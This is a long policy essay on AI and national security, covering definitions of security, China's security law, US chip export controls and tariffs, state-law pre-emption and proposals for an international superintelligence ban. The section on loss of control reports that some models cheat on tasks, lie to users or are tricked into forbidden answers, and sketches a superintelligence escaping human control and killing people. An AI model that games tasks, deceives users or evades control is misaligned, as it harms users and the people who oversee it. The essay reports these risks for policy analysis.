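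To turn industrial strength into military strength, the armed forces have to buy AI systems, train people to use them and connect them to weapons and intelligence. Mahmood himself complains of burdensome procurement rules. Deudney's example of Germany and Japan shows that wealth does not automatically become military force. The example is also relevant to the premise about a rival's behaviour. Few Americans would feel endangered if Canada built the best model, so the argument is about China and a few other states, and it needs evidence of what those governments intend.

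The weakest step is the claim that a lead protects the country that holds it. Mahmood writes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, catch up with frontier systems in three months on average. He also thinks that foreign states can steal American models. If both claims are right, a capability that an American company develops in January could be available to a terrorist group by April. The United States might still have the best models, but that would give it little protection against such an attack, because the group would need only a model good enough to carry it out.

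The security value of a lead depends on what defenders can do before everyone else catches up, and even a short lead can help. If power companies get a new model three months before attackers do, they can use it to find and repair flaws in their software. Clayton's claim that being first helps the country manage the risks is plausible in that case, but less so for biological weapons, because nobody can develop, test and distribute a vaccine against an unknown virus in three months. Mahmood also expects defence against an engineered virus to cost far more than making one.

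Some people expect technological leads to grow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that once AI systems automate AI research, a lead of a few months could become decisive. If he is right, the fourth premise becomes much stronger for competition between states. But his argument also depends on the leader preventing the theft of its models and keeping control of what it builds.

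People who accept the whole argument still disagree about what to do. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that Wiles and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, have encouraged some oversight of frontier models, while David Sacks, the former AI czar, and Michael worry that regulation could slow companies down or reduce competition. Kupor told her that everyone in the administration agreed that "we need to win". That shared goal doesn't settle whether winning requires a safety review to prevent a disaster or the removal of that review because it takes too long.

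Only one country can hold a technological lead, whereas many can have safe borders at the same time. If two states each treat the lead as part of their security, any success by one becomes a threat to the other, even when neither plans an attack. Wolfers's definition of security also covers only values already acquired, so only the country in front could claim a lead as something to keep secure. France or India would have to argue for something else, such as reliable access to AI on terms that leave them free to make their own decisions. Every state could have such access at once, and the claim fits Ullman's concern about policy choices.

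### China's holistic concept

China has written a broad definition into law. Xi Jinping introduced the "holistic national security concept" in April 2014 and named eleven fields, from political and military security to culture, technology and ecology. The National Security Law of July 2015 then defined national security as relative freedom from danger and from internal and external threats to the state's power to govern, its sovereignty, unity and territorial integrity, the people's welfare, sustainable economic and social development, and "other major national interests". The definition also includes the ability to maintain that condition.

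China's law treats political security as the fundamental element, with economic security as the foundation and military, cultural and social security as safeguards. Political security centers on the rule of the Communist Party and the socialist system. The law directs the state to prevent subversion and foreign infiltration and to stop the spread of unlawful and harmful information online. A chatbot that tells users how to organize a peaceful campaign for multiparty elections could therefore count as a security problem in China, though in most democracies it would be providing ordinary political information.

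AI has gradually moved into this framework:

- In July 2017 the State Council's national AI plan described the technology as a new focus of international competition, and warned that it could affect employment, economic security and social stability.
- Rules of August 2023 for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Services able to influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment.
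- In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, in the part of its decision that deals with national security.
- In October 2025 the committee's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan listed AI among the emerging fields in which China should build its national security capacity.
- An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1, 2026. One article supports AI research and computing power and also calls for stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision.

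The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official text about preventing accidents can read in English as if it were about enemies. But the concept is broad even allowing for translation. A single broad concept helps a government prepare for a crisis that involves several ministries, such as an AI fault that disrupts both food deliveries and payments. However, the definition has no severity threshold, and "other major national interests" could include almost anything. It also ties the population's safety to the party's hold on power, although the two can conflict. For example, officials who conceal a fatal AI failure to avoid unrest may protect the party but leave people exposed to the same fault.

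### Disinformation, unemployment and democratic order

Another version of the broad view holds that AI could damage democracy without an invasion or coup. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2023 that democracy is a conversation, and that machines that master language could destroy people's ability to hold it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warned in 2025 that groups of coordinated AI agents could pose as independent citizens, create a false impression of public agreement and adapt their messages as people respond. The World Economic Forum's expert surveys for 2024 and 2025 ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the following two years, but those surveys measure concern. Experiments have tested whether AI can persuade people, but changing opinions in an experiment falls well short of showing that AI could undermine an election.

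Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He argued that democracy's balance of power depends on ordinary people having leverage through the economic value they create. Governments need workers' taxes, and workers can strike. If AI systems did most of the work, the state could fund itself by taxing a few companies and strikes would have little effect, so politicians would have less reason to listen to voters.

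History only partly supports this argument. In the early 1930s, unemployment reached roughly a quarter of the labour force or more in both Germany and the United States. German democracy collapsed, but the United States remained a democracy and built a welfare state. Mass unemployment may severely strain a democracy, but its institutions and the government's response also matter. Neither country faced the permanent loss of workers' leverage that Amodei describes.

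A democracy that uses security powers against such dangers could damage what it wants to protect. A government that treated every misleading post about migration as a threat to democratic order would be close to China's approach to social stability. A claim that democratic order is under threat is safer when it names particular procedures, such as free elections, independent courts and a press that can criticize ministers. An automated campaign that sends voters the wrong polling date directly attacks an election, while a crude but lawful cartoon of the prime minister does not, even if an AI system drew it and millions of people saw it.

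### Whether everything then qualifies

Critics object that on the broad view almost any policy becomes a matter of national security. Better mathematics teaching would count because it produces more engineers, and cheap electricity and faster building permits would count because they help to attract and build data centres. Ullman came to share part of this worry. Florini and Simmons quote his 1995 warning that if "national security" covered every serious threat to a state and its citizens, people would need a different term for threats from foreign armed forces. He wrote that applying the label to problems that the state's "organs of violence" are unlikely to help solve "accomplishes nothing except obfuscation".

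Defenders of the broad view can reply that Ullman's 1983 definition already contains a severity threshold. A nationwide halt in bank lending within a week would meet it, but a slow loss of call-centre jobs over fifteen years would not. Amodei's forecast is harder to classify because five years may or may not be "a relatively brief span of time". The threshold excludes many everyday problems, though officials still have to judge borderline cases.

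The condition about policy choices is much looser. It sets no time limit and protects the choices of companies as well as governments, so a new tax or a successful foreign competitor could meet it by significantly narrowing a company's options. The condition would work better if it applied only when a state could no longer decide on war, alliances or essential services without another state's consent. It would then cover a threatened shutdown of a country's hospitals and banks, but not second place in a ranking of AI models.

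Ullman's 1995 test is stricter, but governments can get around it. A problem qualifies if the state's organs of violence are likely to be part of the solution, so officials can make almost any problem qualify by giving it to soldiers or spies. An intelligence chief now leads American discussions of AI policy, but his appointment alone does not show that every subject on the agenda is a security threat.

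Another reply is that the label can be broad but should not carry any special powers. A government could then plan for mass unemployment or a failure of foreign AI services as national security problems, but it would still have to justify each coercive measure separately. The EU court's ruling on telecommunications data follows this approach, since it limits what a state may do even against a proven threat. The label and the powers are no longer separate when a statute grants a power as soon as an official declares that national security is at stake.

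## How economic, industrial and human-rights goals are pursued with security powers

Several American statutes allow the government, once a president or cabinet secretary has made a finding about security, to tax imports, refuse export licences or tell a company which customers to serve first. Officials have used these powers for goals that are not security in the narrow sense, including protecting steel jobs, raising money from chip sales and punishing the surveillance of a persecuted minority.

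### Three justifications

A government can argue that an economic, industrial or human-rights goal serves national security. Suppose the only American factory that makes a part for guided missiles is about to close. Paying to keep it open is industrial policy, but the armed forces know how many of the parts they need each year, so anyone can check whether the subsidy makes sense. The argument gets weaker as the reasoning gets longer, as in the claim that cheap electricity is a security matter because it attracts data centres. Defenders of the St Lawrence Seaway, an example Wolfers used, reasoned in much the same way.

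A legislature can also write the goal into the legal definition of security, so that officials need not show any connection with war. This helps in an emergency. If the law counts repairing the power grid as national defence, the government can move an electricity company to the front of the queue for transformers after a hurricane. The typical abuse is to treat the definition as evidence of a threat. In 2018 President Trump put tariffs on imported steel, including Canadian steel, on national security grounds, although his defence secretary, James Mattis, had written that the armed forces needed only about 3 percent of American steel production.

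In other cases, a government values a goal for its own sake and uses a security law only for the legal power it provides, so nobody needs to claim that the goal is security. For example, if a government's companies are selling cameras to a foreign police force that imprisons people for their religion, its export-control law may be the quickest way to stop the sales. The danger is that officials will use such a law to get around the legislature. A president who expects Congress to reject a new tax may declare an emergency and collect the money as a tariff.

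### What the statutes count as security

The table compares the wording of four federal statutes.

| Statute | Main power | Wording that admits wider goals |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Make companies accept and prioritize contracts; fund production | "National defense" includes "military and energy production or construction" |
| Trade Expansion Act, Section 232 (1962) | Restrict imports that threaten to impair national security | Officials must recognize "the close relation of the economic welfare of the Nation to our national security" |
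| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Block transactions and freeze assets after declaring an emergency | A foreign threat to "the national security, foreign policy, or economy of the United States" |
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Require licences for exports and refuse them | Security requires American "leadership in the science, technology, engineering, and manufacturing sectors" |

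The Defense Production Act treats domestic industry as a means to security and also defines "national defense" broadly. Its findings, in GovInfo's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2025), state that American security depends on what domestic industry can supply. Its definition, which the legal site FindLaw reproduces, covers homeland security, stockpiling, space and energy. According to amendment notes on GovInfo, Congress added emergency preparedness to the definition in 1994 and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in a later law. A president can therefore use the act after a flood or a terrorist attack, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* explains.

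The emergency powers act lists the economy separately from national security, so a president can act against a purely economic threat without calling it a security threat. Section 232 requires the president to find that imports threaten to impair national security, but unemployment and lost investment in an American industry can help prove it. The emergency act covers only threats that come at least substantially from abroad, and *50 USC 1701* bars the president from using its powers "for any other purpose" than dealing with the declared threat.

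Congress gave the export-control act several purposes that can conflict. It directed officials to restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential, but only as far as necessary and after considering the cost to the American economy. It also listed protecting human rights among the act's purposes. Officials can therefore cite the act to support either allowing or blocking a chip sale.

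### What the courts have changed

In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026). The Supreme Court ended this use of the act by a 6–3 vote in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on February 20, 2026. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the act gives the president no authority to impose tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, an analysis by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that the main distinction is between regulating imports, which the act lets the president do, and taxing, a power the Constitution gives to Congress.

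The Court did not decide whether a trade deficit is a real emergency. Its ruling stopped presidents from using the act to impose tariffs but left them free to name a wide range of threats. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented, thought it strange that a president could block all imports from China but could not put a one-dollar tariff on them. Under the ruling, a president could still try to use the act to keep out a Chinese company's AI servers, but not to tax them.

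Judges have interfered much less with Section 232. In *PrimeSource v. United States* (2023), a federal appeals court allowed Trump to extend his steel tariffs to products such as nails. Courts scrutinize export controls even less, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the usual judicial review of government agencies.

### AI chips: the military case and the sales

The United States first justified its controls on AI chips on military grounds. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips and computers containing them. The rule also covered the manufacture of advanced chips and the use of chips in supercomputers, according to the bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Officials said China could use the chips to design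 weapons and speed up military planning, and they also mentioned human-rights abuses. In a later notice, the bureau described the aim as limiting China's access to chips "critical for military advantage".

This argument can hold even on the narrow view, because a state that trains a model to find targets needs large numbers of these chips. But hospitals and weapons laboratories can use the same chips, and American officials have little chance of finding out where a chip goes after it is sold. A general restriction therefore also blocks many harmless buyers.

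The aims soon went beyond weapons. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said three weeks before the 2022 rule that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain key technologies. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a paper by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes December 2024 rules that aimed to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. A weaker chip industry would probably hold back the Chinese armed forces, but it would also hold back Chinese phone and car makers.

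Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed a weaker chip called the H20 to stay within American export limits. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence to export it, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In August, although the chip had not changed, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and a similar AMD chip in China. Critics said the arrangement resembled a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids. The 2018 act also bars the government from charging fees for export licences.

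In December 2025, after meeting President Xi, Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by the bureau's measure of processing performance. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in* (2026) lists the conditions the bureau set in January 2026. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, Chinese buyers had to follow screening procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

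The government also collected a 25 percent tariff on the chips, which are made in Taiwan. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a report that the companies had to send them through the United States so that officials could collect the tariff. Trump imposed it under Section 232, the law against imports that threaten national security. He exempted chips for American data centres, so the tariff fell mainly on chips that were about to be re-exported.

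### Whether a payment can offset a security threat

A tariff does not change what a chip can do. If a Chinese laboratory could use an H200 to train a model that finds flaws in American military networks, it could still do so after paying 25 percent more. The higher price could reduce the danger if it cut sales sharply, but the limit on quantities already restricted sales directly. Tariff revenue could also pay for better network defences, but it goes into the government's general funds.

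The government answers that the sales were safe enough without the payment. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the H20 was only America's fourth-best chip, and that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the H200 sales in January 2026, saying that controls should change as technology changes and that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology industry. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that a ban would mainly help Nvidia's Chinese competitors.

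This answer is coherent, because a chip that was dangerous in 2022 may be less so once the leading companies have moved on to better ones. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. But the tariff would not have made dangerous sales safe, and if the sales were already safe, it was a way to raise money and had no security purpose. Either way, the tariff does not show that the 2022 controls were a pretext, since a different administration wrote them three years earlier.

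The government's answer depends more on the buyer checks than on the tariff, and some evidence suggests the checks were weak. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports on licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November. By May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The *New York Times* also found that some approved firms had links to suppliers of China's armed forces.

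Beijing undercut the hope of keeping China dependent on American chips by restricting H200 imports, because it wants Chinese companies to use Chinese processors. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 it said it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason.

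### The rule on remote access

A Chinese company can also rent time on American chips in another country, such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department's rule against this practice took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on sales. The same page describes the bureau's mission as advancing "national security, foreign policy, and economic objectives".

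Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to five further countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, where officials fear that dealers will pass the chips on. The threshold is low, at about the combined power of 760 H200 chips. Systems that only recommend products or content to users are exempt, which fits the stated threat because such systems are of little use for designing weapons.

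The rule suits its purpose better than the H200 tariff did, but the bureau may lack the authority to issue all of it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export. The bureau had also backed a bill that would give it authority over remote access, which Congress has not passed.

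Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip-control bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying America's best chips or using them remotely, according to Lau and colleagues. Trump's position seems more flexible. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, he suggested in November that Nvidia could sell its more powerful Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

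### Surveillance in Xinjiang

In October 2019 the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organizations to its Entity List, which names foreign buyers that need a licence for American goods. Twenty were police bodies in the Xinjiang region, and the other eight were technology companies, including the camera maker Hikvision and the face-recognition developers SenseTime and Megvii. The department said the 28 organizations had taken part in mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

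Face-recognition software that tracks Uyghurs in Xinjiang does not endanger American territory or lives, and the Commerce Department did not claim that it did. It listed the organizations for acting against American foreign policy interests, which is a separate ground for listing. In 2023 it confirmed in its regulations that those interests include protecting human rights around the world. The case for the listings is fairly honest because Congress named human rights as a purpose of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the decision was really about the stated goal, and refusing to supply parts for surveillance responds directly to the surveillance.

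But governments can easily trade such goals away. In June 2020 Trump told the news site Axios that he had held off on other sanctions over Xinjiang because he was "in the middle of a major trade deal". A human-rights listing is more credible when it depends on the company's conduct. In October 2024 the department removed the network company Sandvine from the list after it promised to leave countries where governments had used its products to censor the internet and watch dissidents.

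### Energy and state AI laws

On January 20, 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency. In the order, he warned that new technology would increase demand for power, and three days later he said he would use the declaration to speed up the building of power plants for AI. Data centres need a great deal of electricity, and the Defense Production Act already treats energy production as part of national defence. But the order's definition of energy covers oil, gas, coal, uranium and hydropower and leaves out wind and solar, which companies can often build quickly. A government concerned above all about an electricity shortage would have little reason to exclude them.

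The race with China also features in the debate over pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. The order opens by linking American leadership in AI to national and economic security. The law firm Bracewell reports that the Justice Department has merged the unit that brings these cases into its Super Intelligence Task Force.

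Here the administration gives a security reason but relies on ordinary powers, such as lawsuits and conditions on grants. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the president cannot eliminate state laws by order. Pressure can still lead states to change their laws. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

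A single national rule may be a good idea for economic reasons that do not depend on China having an AI industry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates from its own assumptions that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would bring in more tax. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the association's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said at a panel in December that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses.

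The security argument better supports a narrower federal pre-emption of state AI laws. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports the National Governors Association's proposal that Washington oversee national and international risks while states continue to regulate how people use AI in fields they already supervise. A model that helps make a biological weapon endangers every state, but a rule about how Denver landlords may use AI to choose tenants has almost no effect on the balance of power with China.

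### A practical test

Security is less likely to be the real reason for a measure if the government would still choose it without the stated threat, or if the measure does not fit that threat. The WTO panel in the Russian transit case applied a weak form of the second test when it required measures to be at least plausible as protection.

The October 2022 chip controls do well on the first question, because without a military threat an American government would have had little reason to keep its companies out of a very large market. Their fit is weaker, since they also block harmless buyers and left remote access open for years. The H200 tariff fails on both, because a government would want the revenue even without a threat, and the payment doesn't protect anyone. The limit on quantities and the buyer checks at least address the danger, whatever their faults in practice.

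Judging by the industry's own arguments, companies would probably still want broad pre-emption if the race with China ended. Pre-emption could still be good policy, but its supporters should defend it on economic grounds and seek the power from Congress in the ordinary way.

It is hard to be certain whether a measure is motivated by a security threat, because officials often have several motives and do not always know which one was decisive. What a government exempts is often better evidence than what it declares, as when an energy emergency leaves out wind and solar, or a tariff on imports declared dangerous spares the chips that stay in the country. Another clue is what would lead officials to lift the measure. If they can name a change in a rival's conduct or in the technology, they probably have a particular threat in mind, but not if they would lift it only for a better price.

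## The view that humanity's survival is what must be secured

The narrow and broad views both define a threat by the danger it poses to a state. Some researchers and campaigners think this is the wrong starting point for the gravest AI risk. If a superintelligence escaped human control and killed everyone, it would not matter which country's company had built it. They think security policy should aim to protect humanity as a whole, and that governments make the danger worse when they think only of their own countries.

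### Macrosecuritization and great-power rivalry

Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver of the Copenhagen School introduced the term "macrosecuritization" for such claims in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). It means securitization in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state. Most securitization happens between states or similar groups, because they can easily present each other as threats. It is harder to find an audience for a threat to all of humanity. Macrosecuritization can group many smaller threats under a central one. During the Cold War, for example, American officials treated an Italian election, land reform in Guatemala and a Soviet satellite as parts of a single struggle against communism.

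The best-known attempt to present AI as a threat to humanity's survival is a one-sentence statement from 2023, in which hundreds of researchers and executives placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In their sample of American texts, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that technical and scientific organizations mostly described AI as a possible threat to humanity as a whole, while government bodies focused more on their own departments' concerns.

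The political scientist Nathan Sears asked why states so often fail to act on threats to everyone. The memorial page *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023* reproduces the abstract of his dissertation, which he completed shortly before his death in March 2023. He studied three cases:

- **Atomic energy, 1942–1946.** The United States proposed international control of nuclear technology, but wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.
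- **The Biological Weapons Convention, 1968–1972.** The two rivals agreed to ban a whole class of weapons. The treaty provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme.
- **AI, from 2014.** Scientists warned of a danger to humanity while the great powers increasingly competed for the technology.

Sears attributed the outcomes to consensus or rivalry among the great powers, which decide whether a warning leads to action because there is no world government to speak or act for humanity. He named three influences on these powers: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups have the influence and motive to persuade the state, and what leaders believe about the threats they face. When these favour a national view of security, fear of rival powers outweighs fear of human extinction.

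All three influences look unfavourable for AI. The balance between the United States and China could shift quickly, companies and armed forces have reasons to argue for speed, and President Trump has called technological dominance a national security imperative. Sears concluded that security is better understood as the survival of humanity, and he warned that treating such dangers as national security problems could make them worse. For example, a government that fears falling behind may shorten safety tests, and its rival may then do the same.

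Three cases are too few to show that rivalry is always decisive. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, argue that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons and climate change has failed so far, and look for the explanation in how people think about time. To accept a warning of extinction, people must accept that humanity's future may be finite. Another obstacle is dependence on the technology itself. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) treats the atomic bomb as a cautionary tale of how states adopt a dangerous technology and then become locked in. If armies and banks come to depend on ever more capable AI, a ban will become more disruptive each year.

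### From loss of control to extinction

One of the fullest versions of the extinction argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are not on track to give a superintelligence reliable goals before they build one. Their argument starts with how companies build AI models, which is by running an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more until the model performs well. Engineers do not write the model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will act in an unfamiliar situation. They add that developers have not solved easier problems either, since users can trick models into giving forbidden answers, and some models cheat on tasks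 or lie to their users.

A superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill people without hating them. It might do so to stop them from building a competitor, or their deaths might be a side effect. For example, if a system's goal was to get as much computing power as possible and it had the means, it might cover farmland with power plants and data centres, and people would starve. If everyone died, engineers could not learn from the failure as they usually do after an accident.

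No state would be spared, because a system able to overpower the country that built it could overpower the others too. A national lead would then be worthless, since people in the leading country would die with everyone else. This conclusion depends entirely on the loss of control. If the leading country could control its superintelligence, its lead might be worth more than any advantage in history, and the national view would regain much of its force. Scher and colleagues reply that one to ten people might then control the system, so most citizens of the leading country would still have reason to be afraid.

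The size of the harm alone doesn't support the argument's conclusion that governments may use the strongest measures available. A measure must also have a good chance of working, milder measures must be inadequate, and the measure must not cause a comparable disaster. The earlier steps, if they are right, settle only the first of the three questions about AI risks. Extinction would destroy everything that national security protects, even on the narrow view, although a definition that requires a hostile human might still exclude extinction that no such person caused. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) makes a similar point about nuclear weapons, arguing that a state that neglects humanity's survival also undermines its own.

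### Yudkowsky's call for air strikes

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in TIME that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die.

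He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the large clusters of processors that companies use for training, track every such processor sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model. They would lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

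Many readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes. In notes he added over the next two days, he explained that he meant conventional strikes and still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. The risk he had in mind was retaliation by a nuclear-armed country. He wanted the allies to announce in advance what they would attack, because he thought unclear warnings had helped start both world wars. He also distinguished force under a law or treaty from private violence, which he did not endorse. He didn't expect governments to adopt his plan.

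### The draft agreement

MIRI's draft treaty sets out a similar policy. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring; approved techniques only |
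| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibition |
| More than 10²³ on a model that already exists | Prohibition |

The upper limit is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the limit allows. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how people use them. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the prohibited level. Someone cheating with one small cluster would therefore make slow progress, but using a hundred hidden clusters might be faster.

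Chip limits would weaken as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in four years, a permitted training run could match one that takes 81 times as much computation today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips, while allowing specialized work such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Whistleblowers could receive asylum. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

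Under the draft, a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. But each inspection would need the consensus of the Executive Council, which would at first consist only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries use their intelligence services to check on each other, although they don't need permission to do that.

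Under Article XII, a state that has credible evidence of prohibited work may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, it must first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must stop once the threat is over. It may not use the article to take territory or change a government. Other members agree not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action.

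Two details widen this power. A single member can act without the council's prior approval, since the review comes afterwards. The draft also assumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization intends to build a superintelligence. A country that secretly trained a large translation model could therefore become a target without evidence that the model was dangerous. Scher and colleagues defend strict limits by arguing that nobody knows at what scale the danger begins.

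### A ban without air strikes

Many people who accept the diagnosis propose a ban but don't ask for military enforcement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the treaties against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 for an international prohibition on superintelligence. If a country outside the agreement tried to build one, members could respond with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation.

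Support for a ban extends well beyond MIRI. In autumn 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. Miotti notes that the signatories included former Democratic national security adviser Susan Rice, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency. The bill would coerce American companies but would not authorize an attack on anyone.

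Supporters of air strikes can object that a determined government may accept sanctions and carry on, as North Korea did when it built nuclear weapons. Miotti's best answer is that advanced AI depends on fewer suppliers than nuclear weapons do. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines needed to produce them. Export controls could therefore slow most countries considerably. They would be less effective against China, which is developing its own chip industry, so a ban without force depends even more on China's agreement.

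### How likely is extinction?

Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent and that no government should accept such a risk. But not all the estimates they quote are specifically for extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance of extinction at 10–20 percent. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, gave a 20 percent probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave 10–25 percent for something going very badly wrong on the scale of civilization. Neither of those outcomes necessarily means that everyone dies.

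Estimates of the risk vary widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median generalist with a strong forecasting record put it at 0.38 percent. Some critics reject the premise that superintelligence is coming. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, says there is no such risk and sees the danger in the people who control the technology.

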